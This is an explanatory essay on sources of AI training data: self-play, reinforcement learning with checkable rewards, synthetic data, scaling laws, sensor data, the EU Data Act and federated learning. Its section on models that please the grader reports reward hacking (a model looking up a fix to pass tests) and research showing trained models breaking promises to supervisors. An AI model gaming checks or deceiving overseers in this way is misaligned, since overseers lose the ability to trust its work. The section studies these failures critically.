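AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general version of the method. AlphaZero started from the rules and random moves, and within 24 hours it was superhuman at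 chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to each move in a position and estimates who will win. A search then explores the promising continuations and selects a move that is usually better than the network's first guess. After AlphaZero finishes a game against itself, the computer trains the network to match the search's choices and predict the actual result, which improves later searches. Self-play therefore supplies both an opponent of the right strength and a steady flow of new examples.

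According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours to overtake Stockfish, then the best chess program. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 of its chips to produce training data by playing the games, and 64 of a newer type to train the network on that data.

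A network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game. AlphaZero had perfect simulators, since a computer can apply the rules of chess without error and with very little computation.

### Questions with checkable answers

Most useful work has no fixed rules or clear winner, but a computer can check some of it by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or by running a program against a set of tests. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

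DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it on problems without showing it any worked solutions. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program gave points for a correct result and for the required format, and the computer then calculated:

push on an answer = (its score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

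A positive push makes that answer's tokens more likely in future, and a negative push makes them less likely. If only correctness counts, the pushes are as follows.

| Right answers out of 16 | Push on each right answer | Push on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | – | 0 |

When only a few of the model's 16 answers to a problem are right, training strongly reinforces those answers. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the problems have to suit its current level.

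The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each and gave 16 answers to each problem, about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer, because the model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. The researchers had not taught it to do this, but the text it learned from contains many examples of people checking their work, so training may have strengthened existing behavior.

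The largest published runs of 2026 do the same thing on a much bigger scale. Xiaomi uses 1,568 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, for a total of about 25,000 attempts per step, compared with 512 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An attempt averages more than 100,000 tokens because the tasks are long, such as repairing a large program or producing documents with office software. This stage cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models and raised its score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. For the smaller model, it cost $0.9 million and raised the score from 48.7 to 65.7.

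Much of the engineering goes into checks that are reliable and take little compute. In one of Xiaomi's security tasks, the model has to write an input that triggers a known bug. Large programs crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the input triggered the right bug. The checker compares the type of error in the crash report and the function where it occurred with those on record for the bug. This comparison takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. The model can practice on tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from a public collection.

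Developers use different methods to combine skills in one model. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage that mixes mathematics, programming, search, office work and safety. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek instead trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning and then had one model learn from them.

After the prediction stage, DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash without any new algorithm, and it credits "essentially all of the observed gains" from this later training to more, better and more varied tasks. If that holds for other models, the supply of good tasks now limits this kind of learning much as the supply of labels once limited image recognition.

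### Models that set their own problems

Writing tasks by hand takes a lot of work. Generating the data for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which AI agents can practice, took five months of human effort, according to *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Several research groups have therefore had models write the tasks as well. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems described in *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a model poses problems, tries to solve them and learns from an automatic check, with no outside examples.

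The problem-setter needs a score of its own. Liu and colleagues use a formula in which p is the share of attempts that solve the problem:

difficulty score = 1 − |2p − 1|

The score is 1 when half the attempts succeed, and 0 when all or none do. This matches the table above, where the solver learns nothing from a group of identical results.

In Explorer-Zero, the setter explores a simulated environment, completes a task in it, and saves the final state and some intermediate ones. The solver gets only a description of the task, and the computer checks whether the solver reaches the same states. Every task is possible because the setter has already done it. The intermediate states allow partial credit, which matters for hard tasks. If a solver succeeds 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and without partial credit the model learns nothing from them.

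Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model this way, and it completed 59.7% of AppWorld's test tasks. Reinforcement learning on the human-written tasks gave 62.7%, and training on both kinds of task did better still. In this environment at least, the tasks the model set itself gave nearly all the benefit of the human-written ones. But people built AppWorld, and the method needs an environment like it to explore.

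The problems that a model invents for its own training can become less useful in longer runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model with 7 billion weights try to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unproved theorem, a second copy of the model invented an easier, related one. When this copy was scored only on difficulty, it drifted toward long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. Much of the solver's practice didn't help it prove the original theorems.

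The remedy was a third copy, the guide, which marked down irrelevant or clumsy problems. With it, the small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights, but it had made roughly a thousand or more attempts at each theorem, while the larger model made four. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, and the researchers estimate that self-play would eventually solve 7% more theorems than it would. The guide accounts for only a small part of that advantage (67.1% of theorems solved with it and 65.5% without).

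Another problem setter, in *CompassPlay* (2026), learned to copy the example problems in its instructions and did so until the researchers rewarded novelty. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites research that found that self-play normally collapses unless developers control what enters the training set and tie the score to something real.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

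David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that data from an AI system's own actions will "dwarf the scale of human data". According to them, developers in mathematics, programming and science have used or will soon use most of the human material that can still improve a strong model, and that material doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. A fixed set of computer-generated examples doesn't solve the problem either, because an improving model will outgrow it. Data from a system's own experience avoids this problem because it becomes more advanced as the system improves.

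The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Bailey and colleagues' experiment supports the point that a fixed stock of training material limits learning. When they stopped training the problem-setter, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it produced and had little left to learn from.

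Silver and Sutton also object to scores that rest on human opinion. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, a system can't discover a good recipe that the expert would underrate, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tasted. They call scores based on such results grounded, and list heart rates, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels as possible sources. Connected devices would matter again, because sensors measure many of these quantities. But they also point out that physical experience takes time. A drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight, even with more computing power.

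Events since 2025 fit the part of the argument about mathematics and code. The speed-up in capabilities that Epoch AI found after September 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Human data still matters, though. Xiaomi's larger model processes 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens in each step of reinforcement learning, so it would need between 8,000 and 11,000 steps to match the 30 trillion tokens of its first stage of training. Reinforcement learning also works only because that first stage has already made the model good enough to succeed sometimes.

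Critics doubt that the method can spread far beyond subjects with clear answers. Most research on self-play stays within such subjects, according to the literature survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), because there is no obvious way to score a short story or a scientific hypothesis. Researchers naturally start with easy cases, so this pattern alone doesn't show that harder ones are impossible. Developers already use models as judges for open-ended work. At Xiaomi, a judge compares 16 web pages that a model designed for the same request and rewards the better ones. But a judge can reward only the quality it can recognize, so this brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove.

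They themselves propose letting a second network combine measured signals according to a user's goal, and correcting that network when the user is unhappy. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. This seems workable for fitness, but it is harder to see what the signals would be for a fair legal settlement, or how a user would notice in time that a long-term plan was going wrong.

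### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can learn the wrong behavior from a good score. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, a model has to repair an old version of a program, and tests check the repair. During one attempt, the model installed a newer release of the same program and looked up the fix, which can pass the tests just as honest work can. Xiaomi's engineers removed leftover solutions, cut off network access, and had another AI agent search for further ways to cheat. The agent found many that the engineers had missed, and they repeated the process until it found no more. DeepSeek's researchers had met a related problem in 2025. When a neural network gave the scores, the model learned to exploit the network's errors, so the researchers used fixed rules for mathematics and code.

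A deeper worry is that a model learns to seek the grader's approval in general. This is hard to detect, because such a model does what the developer wants whenever the grader rewards it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish seeking the grader's approval from following the developer's wishes. They worked with intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If a model follows the grader, the copies should behave differently, each favoring what the grader rewards according to its documents.

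In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then can't finish the task without it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. In coding tests, later versions also followed the grader more often, but their choices between other authorities changed little. The trend was stronger in some tests than others. OpenAI trains its models further before release, so these numbers don't measure how often customers encounter broken promises. But they show that more training against a score can make a model better at its tasks and less trustworthy. This is a serious objection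 to relying on experience alone, especially for work that people can't easily check.

### When a model trains on its own output

Synthetic data is training material that a computer has produced, such as self-play games, invented theorems, and articles that a language model writes to train its successor. Whether such data helps depends on how it is processed before training.

When models learn from other models' output without any check, errors accumulate and variety disappears. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of ordinary text, and a model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing the word. The model then can't write it, and if the next model learns only from this one's output, the word is lost permanently. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is 84%. Rare facts, unusual styles and minority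 dialects are also at risk. Researchers call this model collapse. Keeping the original human text in every training set prevents this form of it, because that text supplies the rare words again each time.

Besides preventing damage, checking a model's answers lets developers keep only the right ones, which gives them training data much better than the model's average output. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek selected the best of the model's own answers and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

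The check that decides which of a model's answers become training data has to be very accurate when problems are hard. Suppose it accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is correct half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 31% if the model is correct 10% of the time, and to 83% if it is correct 1% of the time. A check that works well today can therefore fill the training data with wrong answers when developers move on to harder problems.

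Developers now test the tasks and their checks too. Xiaomi runs each coding test eight times before and after applying a known correct solution, and keeps the test only if repeated runs give the same result. An AI agent also reviews four attempts at each task to find wrong solutions that passed and right ones that failed. DeepSeek removes duplicate tasks, adjusts the difficulty, and audits a task again whenever a new training run uses it. During training, Xiaomi drops every group of attempts that all passed or all failed, since the model can't learn from them.

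### Computing power in place of devices

The results above point to a source of training data other than connected devices, which machines need in ever greater numbers according to the popular forecast. Where a computer can both generate practice and check it, a developer can turn computing power directly into training data. In reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's larger model, 43.8% of the computation went into producing attempts, 12.7% into grading them, and 43.5% into adjusting the weights. More than half of the computation for this stage was therefore used to produce data, without any sensors.

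Some of this work runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Each attempt needs an isolated virtual computer in which the model can run programs and change files. DeepSeek operated millions of these at once for V4.1-Flash and fits more than 2,500 on each server. As this kind of learning grows, it raises demand for ordinary processors and memory as well as AI chips.

This means that capability depends more on computing power, and less on devices, than the forecast assumes. But computation can replace data from devices only where software can substitute for real-world measurement. A computer can check a proof completely, but the results of a simulated drug trial are only as accurate as the simulation. Work on robots, factories and medicine still requires real-world measurements, and devices may be valuable there.

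### How much people still design

"Autonomous" describes the marking of answers fairly well, but not the whole process. DeepSeek's researchers chose the problems, scoring rules, number of attempts and answer format for R1-Zero, and even this model had first learned from human text. It was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, so the researchers added thousands of conversational examples and a score for staying in one language. The language score slightly lowered accuracy, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

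Systems that set their own problems also depend on people. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues tuned their guide by hand, reading the invented theorems, finding their flaws and rewriting the guide's instructions. DeepSeek trains V4.1-Flash to build tasks, with scores for difficulty and correctness, and calls this ability "far from perfect". The process also starts from material made by people, namely public code and the daily work of employees and partners.

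Human effort has moved from labeling single examples to designing tasks and the checks that grade a model's attempts. Each example now takes far less human work, because one good check can grade millions of attempts, while a label on a photograph covers only that photograph. However, a design mistake now affects every example that depends on it. AI systems have begun to do some of the design as well.

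### Learning after release

Today's language models mostly don't learn directly from their users. DeepSeek, for example, publishes V4.1-Flash as a set of weights that anyone can download, and these numbers stay the same however often people use the model. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that little or no information usually carries over from one conversation to the next. Developers can have a system save notes and reread them later, which makes it more useful to a particular person but doesn't change the weights.

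Learning from use happens between versions. DeepSeek asks employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their work and, if they wish, to send back the records. Its engineers look for tasks the model did badly, recreate the situation with imitation software, and train the next model on it. A failure at one company can thus improve the model for every later user, but only after people have collected, filtered and tested the data.

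Changing the weights continuously would be faster but riskier. New training can overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, though Bailey and colleagues saw no sign of it in 200 rounds on a fixed set of theorems. A product with millions of users gets a much less orderly stream of examples, some from people trying to corrupt it. Safety tests done before release would also no longer apply to the model in use. Some developers are experimenting with small updates on users' own devices. The lifelong learning that Silver and Sutton hope for remains mostly a research goal, and the large gains since 2025 have come from training runs that ended before anyone outside the company used the model.

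## What data from devices adds to AI models

The world produces far more data than any AI model learns from. Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At roughly four bytes a token, that is 144 terabytes. Larini estimates that the world created or copied 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025, which means it took about a fiftieth of a second to produce that much data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, and *DeepSeek-V4* each report on a newer model that used no more text than Qwen3.

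| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) | Terabytes | World output at the 2025 rate (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | 144 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 132 | 19 |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 | 95 | 14 |

If only the number of bytes mattered, connected devices would produce enough data every second to train 48 models like Qwen3. The popular forecast of AI growth holds only if some version of this is true.

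### Why bytes are a poor measure

Useful data has patterns that a model can learn but hasn't learned yet. If a thermostat reports the temperature every minute and the room stays at 21.0 degrees all year, a model learns this from the first few readings, and the other half a million add nothing. Random noise varies, but it has no pattern to learn either. A model that predicts the tosses of a fair coin has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss, and a billion more tosses won't lower it.

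Those patterns must also be relevant to the task. With enough readings, a model can predict a refrigerator's power use very well, but those readings don't make it better at writing software.

Developers discard much of the data they collect, even from the web. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It then sorted the pages by subject, removed near-copies and filtered each group for quality. Together with code and scientific documents, this gave 13.7 trillion unique tokens. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens by repeating some of the material. It used the code 2.3 times on average and the science and engineering texts 2.1 times, but at most 71% of the web text in languages other than English. For a model meant mainly for coding and reasoning, Reflection evidently preferred repeating good code to adding more web pages.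 Sensor readings would have to be at least as useful as the repeated code to be worth including in such a model's training data.

Choosing what to discard is difficult. Reflection tested standard quality filters on the technical web pages it had decided to keep, and found they would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens. People still disagree this much about which web text is valuable after studying it for years, and they have much less experience with readings from pumps and elevators.

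Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, assume that one second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text, or 120 bytes. A security camera that records 4 megabits a second produces 500,000 bytes in that time, so a byte of text is worth about 4,000 bytes of compressed video. The 30-token figure is a rough assumption, and it is probably too high for footage of an empty corridor.

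### The scaling law and its data term

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size, data and compute. DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

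loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

With the published value of β, 0.28, doubling the data multiplies the third term by 2^(−0.28), or 0.82, cutting it by about 18%. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much data, and halving it again takes 12 times that amount. The formula gives these diminishing returns even when the text is good.

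More data was still very useful in 2022, because developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher, but gave it a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colored dots in a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors later confirmed, and that rounding had made the published formula even less accurate. Their value for β is 0.366, so doubling the data cuts the data term by 22%, and halving the term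 takes 6.7 times as much data. The DeepMind paper's practical advice, about 20 tokens for each weight, still held after the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed it after testing various changes to the analysis.

With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses for a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion weights:

| Training tokens | Data term | Total loss |
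|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion (as for Chinchilla) | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.058 | 1.957 |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 1.913 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.899 |

Even unlimited text would lower the total loss by less than 4%. A small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability, so the table doesn't show that more data is useless. All five rows also lie outside the range of the original runs, which used 5 to 500 billion tokens. But training on each extra token takes more compute, and at some point that compute is better used on a larger model.

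The formula has another weakness that matters here. It adds separate terms for size and data, so the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact, and that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate terms predict. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, a sixth constant that they fitted along with the others:

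loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

On their own training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's runs, the error fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar interaction when models train repeatedly on the same limited text. Having too little unique text hurt larger models more. They tested only small models, with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights. If the pattern holds for large ones, fresh data becomes more valuable as computing power grows, which would support the forecast.

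However, D in these formulas measures the amount of text or code similar to the material used to test the model. A computer can store a trillion thermostat readings as a trillion tokens, but developers can't use the scaling laws for language to predict how much, if at all, those readings would lower the loss on text.

### Whether human text is running out

Device data would be more attractive if developers ran out of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for poor quality and repeated use of the same text. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

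Their first estimate, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It was wrong because developers found more usable text than the researchers had expected. Carefully filtered web pages proved at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of the stock fivefold. Developers also found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The current estimate of the stock could also be too low.

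The period they forecast has now begun. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets are growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset the size of Qwen3's in spring 2025 would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. However, the forecast is hard to check because the newer published datasets are smaller and the leading American companies keep their figures secret.

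Developers already act as though good text is scarce. Alibaba used a model that can read images to extract trillions of additional tokens from PDF files, and had other models write trillions more. Reflection also converted scanned documents to text on a large scale. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but that the benefit fell quickly after that. Beam's average of 1.7 passes is well within that limit.

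Better training methods also let models learn more from the same amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied training with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. It combined repeated passes over the text, larger models, stronger safeguards against memorization, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. The best recipe could in principle match the ordinary one with 5.17 times less data. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text as an extra exercise, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. These experiments used a few hundred million tokens, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Qwen3 used, so the savings may be different at full scale.

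A developer can also make the model larger without adding training text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this could bring as much progress as a hundredfold increase in compute would with enough data, but then the gains would level off.

Villalobos and colleagues list three ways to continue after the supply of text runs out: learning from other kinds of data, using synthetic data and using text more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that pictures, video and sound could plausibly triple the usable supply of data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects that these and synthetic data will be enough, although finding the data may be challenging. In both Epoch AI analyses, the main additions are recorded media and machine-written text. Villalobos and colleagues mention astronomical and other scientific measurements only as examples of data that nobody had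 shown to be useful for language models.

### Models trained on device data

Data from devices is much more strongly linked to AI capability in fields where nothing can substitute for measurements. Driving has some of the clearest results. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 541 million training examples made from 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by human safety drivers at Waymo, the robotaxi company. In each example, a model receives five seconds of traffic and predicts how eight road users, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, will move during the next 11 seconds.

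The Waymo researchers compared the models' predictions with what road users had really done, and also let the models drive in a simulator, where an early mistake affects everything that follows. Both prediction and driving improved as the researchers increased compute, data and model size together, although earlier research had suggested that good predictions don't reliably lead to good driving. The prediction loss fell as a power of the training compute, as it does for language models, with the same diminishing returns.

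For a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, so more of the compute went into examples. The researchers suspect that a model needs a great many hours of driving to encounter enough rare situations, and they suggest collecting more data or choosing it better. In driving, then, more sensing probably does make models more capable, as Son claimed.

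Other software turns the sensors' raw output into a list of positions, speeds, traffic lights and road edges before the model receives it. Waymo also removed duplicates and selected for variety, so the training set is a small, carefully chosen extract of what its cars recorded.

Wearable devices best fit the popular idea that everyday use of connected devices supplies data for AI, because people wear them for their own reasons and the data accumulates. In *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024), Google researchers used up to 40 million hours of data from more than 165,000 people. The data included minute-by-minute measurements of heart rate, movement, skin temperature, altitude and the skin's electrical activity. The researchers hid parts of the record and trained a model to fill the gaps, continue a signal into the future, or infer one sensor's readings from the others. The model's performance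 on these tasks followed scaling laws in data, compute and model size, and it could then learn to recognize types of exercise from relatively few labeled examples.

Forty million hours, or 2.4 billion minutes, is much less data than it sounds. If each minute produced 30 two-byte numbers, the whole collection would be 144 gigabytes, a thousandth of the text used to train Qwen3 and about as much as a security camera records in three or four days. The result is encouraging for health monitoring, but recognizing exercise is a modest skill, and filling gaps in a heart-rate record is useful mainly as training for other tasks. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) still presents the approach as a research agenda and lists noisy signals, differences among sensors and among people, privacy, and the devices' limited computing power as unsolved problems.

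Machine monitoring has larger datasets. In 2025 Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, released a forecasting model called Toto. It learned from more than two trillion measurements, such as the load on a server or the number of failed requests, together with public and synthetic series. On Datadog's own benchmark of 2,807 series of such measurements, Toto forecast better than the general-purpose models the company compared it with. This is good evidence that one model can learn from many kinds of machine readings. But the readings come from servers and programs, so the result provides little evidence about the value of data from household devices or factory sensors.

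Robot developers faced the opposite problem, because no large stock of robot data existed. The startup Generalist therefore collected its own, and reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, with 10,000 more arriving each week. Its model GEN-0 predicted the next movements more accurately as the data grew, again following a power law. Models with about a billion weights stopped benefiting from more data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. This fits the interaction between model size and data that Videau and colleagues found in language models. However, Generalist tested its models on its own tasks, and predicting a movement is easier than finishing a job in an unfamiliar kitchen.

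Weather forecasting is probably the greatest success for models that learn from measurements. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records. The European forecasting center ECMWF had produced these records by using a physics-based weather model to merge readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations into one consistent, hourly picture of the atmosphere. GraphCast therefore benefited from decades of physics research as well as measurements. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single chip. ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025.

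Wearables are the only case here in which consumer devices supplied the data as a by-product. More connected devices of an unrelated kind, such as light bulbs, would not have helped the other projects. Waymo employed drivers, Generalist set up a collection program, and governments pay for most weather satellites.

### Whether the gains carry over to general models

A model that forecasts traffic or weather can't answer a legal question, so these successes don't explain the progress of general AI systems. Device data would contribute to that progress only if training on it also improved a model's other abilities.

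Some evidence suggests that training a model on different kinds of data together can improve its abilities with each. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual material, and reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that this improved both its language and its visual abilities. However, pictures have an advantage over most sensor data because people have described so many of them in words. A model can connect a photograph of a bridge with what engineers have written about bridges, but it can't connect vibration readings with a bearing failure unless someone has recorded the failure. Maintenance records, medical notes and repair invoices may therefore be more useful to a general model than the readings themselves.

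Published training mixtures leave little room for device data. Reflection's table for Beam lists 35% of the training tokens as English web pages, 35% as code, 24% as science and engineering, 5% as web pages in other languages, and 0.65% as "other". Even if everything in "other" were sensor readings, which seems unlikely, they would make up less than 1% of the tokens.

So far, researchers working with sensor data have mostly borrowed ideas from general AI. Waymo's researchers turned movements into tokens so they could train their model like a language model, and Google's wearables team cites the success of text and image models as its inspiration. Advances in general AI have made sensor data more useful, with little visible contribution from the data itself. General models have improved quickly with hardly any sensor data, which counts against the forecast's claim that data from connected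 devices makes AI more capable.

That could change if developers want general models to control robots or run factories. Device data would then matter more, but only from devices that record actions and their results.

### What keeps device data out of training

Some valuable device data might never reach AI developers. It is often unclear who may use it. For example, a farmer may own a tractor while its manufacturer holds the readings and a contractor does the driving. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would use private messages at scale, because doing so raises legal problems and the messages are split among competing companies. Both obstacles also apply to device data, which is spread across many more companies.

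An electricity meter that reports every few minutes shows when people get up, when they go on vacation and roughly which appliances they own. Removing the household's name from the data doesn't ensure privacy, since anyone who knows the household's routine could identify it from the pattern of electricity use.

Inconsistent data formats are a more mundane obstacle, but they can take more work to overcome. A file may contain a column called "T1" with the value 71, which could be a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, or the torque of a motor, and only the engineer who installed the sensor may know which. One machine may record every second and another every ten minutes. Text largely avoids these problems because a sentence means much the same on any website.

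Moving the data also takes a lot of network capacity. Eighteen million security cameras, each sending 4 megabits a second day and night, would double the amount of data that the world's phones and other devices now upload over mobile networks. Companies can avoid much of this traffic by processing footage where it is recorded and sending only the results, but then the footage is no longer available for training.

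### The EU Data Act

The European Union has tried to reduce manufacturers' control over this data. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data they generate. Users can be households or companies, and can own or rent the product. On request, the company that holds the data must give the user what is readily available, free of charge. The user can also have the data sent to another firm, such as an independent repair shop, which may have to pay reasonable compensation. New products that go on sale from September 12, 2026 must give users direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible.

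The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it may use non-personal data from the product. Personal data remains subject to the EU's stricter privacy law.

The law both helps and hinders AI training. A developer no longer depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to get data, and if one company owns thousands of machines, the developer needs only that company's agreement. To get data from a million home heat pumps, it might need the consent of a million households. The recipient may use the data only for purposes agreed with the user, and may not use it to develop a competing product. The right to pass data on does not extend to the large platforms that the EU designates as gatekeepers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which are among the firms best able to train large models on it. The law covers raw and lightly processed readings but not the conclusions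 that a company has drawn from them with its own analysis, which are often the most useful part.

The Act was meant mainly to help competition in repairs and other services, and it seems better suited to that than to supplying large training sets. Its only remedy for the unlabeled column "T1" is to require the holder to supply the information needed to interpret the data, and that information is only as good as the holder's records.

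### Federated learning

Federated learning avoids collecting the data at all. Google's researchers introduced the standard method in 2016, and Google has used it to improve the word suggestions on phone keyboards. A central server sends the current model to a group of devices. Each device trains its copy for a few steps on its own data and returns the changed weights. The server then averages them:

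new weights = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

where w_k are the weights from device k, n_k is the number of examples it used, and n is the total for all devices in the group. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

Suppose three factories train a shared model to detect faults without showing each other their readings. For one of the model's weights, a factory with 100 examples returns 1.4, one with 300 returns 1.2 and one with 600 returns 0.9. Multiplying each value by that factory's share of the examples and adding the results gives a new value of 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.04.

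The method's main weakness is handling devices with very different data. In the example, if the machines in the three factories differ, 1.04 may suit none of them, and the smallest factory has the least influence on the result. The devices' changes also partly cancel out, which makes training slow or unstable. Developers can let each device adjust the shared model to its own circumstances, but this requires more computation on the device. Very few connected devices have a dedicated AI processor, so most would have difficulty running even the basic method.

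The privacy protection is also incomplete. Researchers at MIT showed in 2019 that they could reconstruct training pictures from the updates that a device sends. Cryptography can let the server see only the sum of many updates, but it makes it harder to notice a participant who deliberately sends harmful ones. Devices can also add random noise, which makes the model less accurate.

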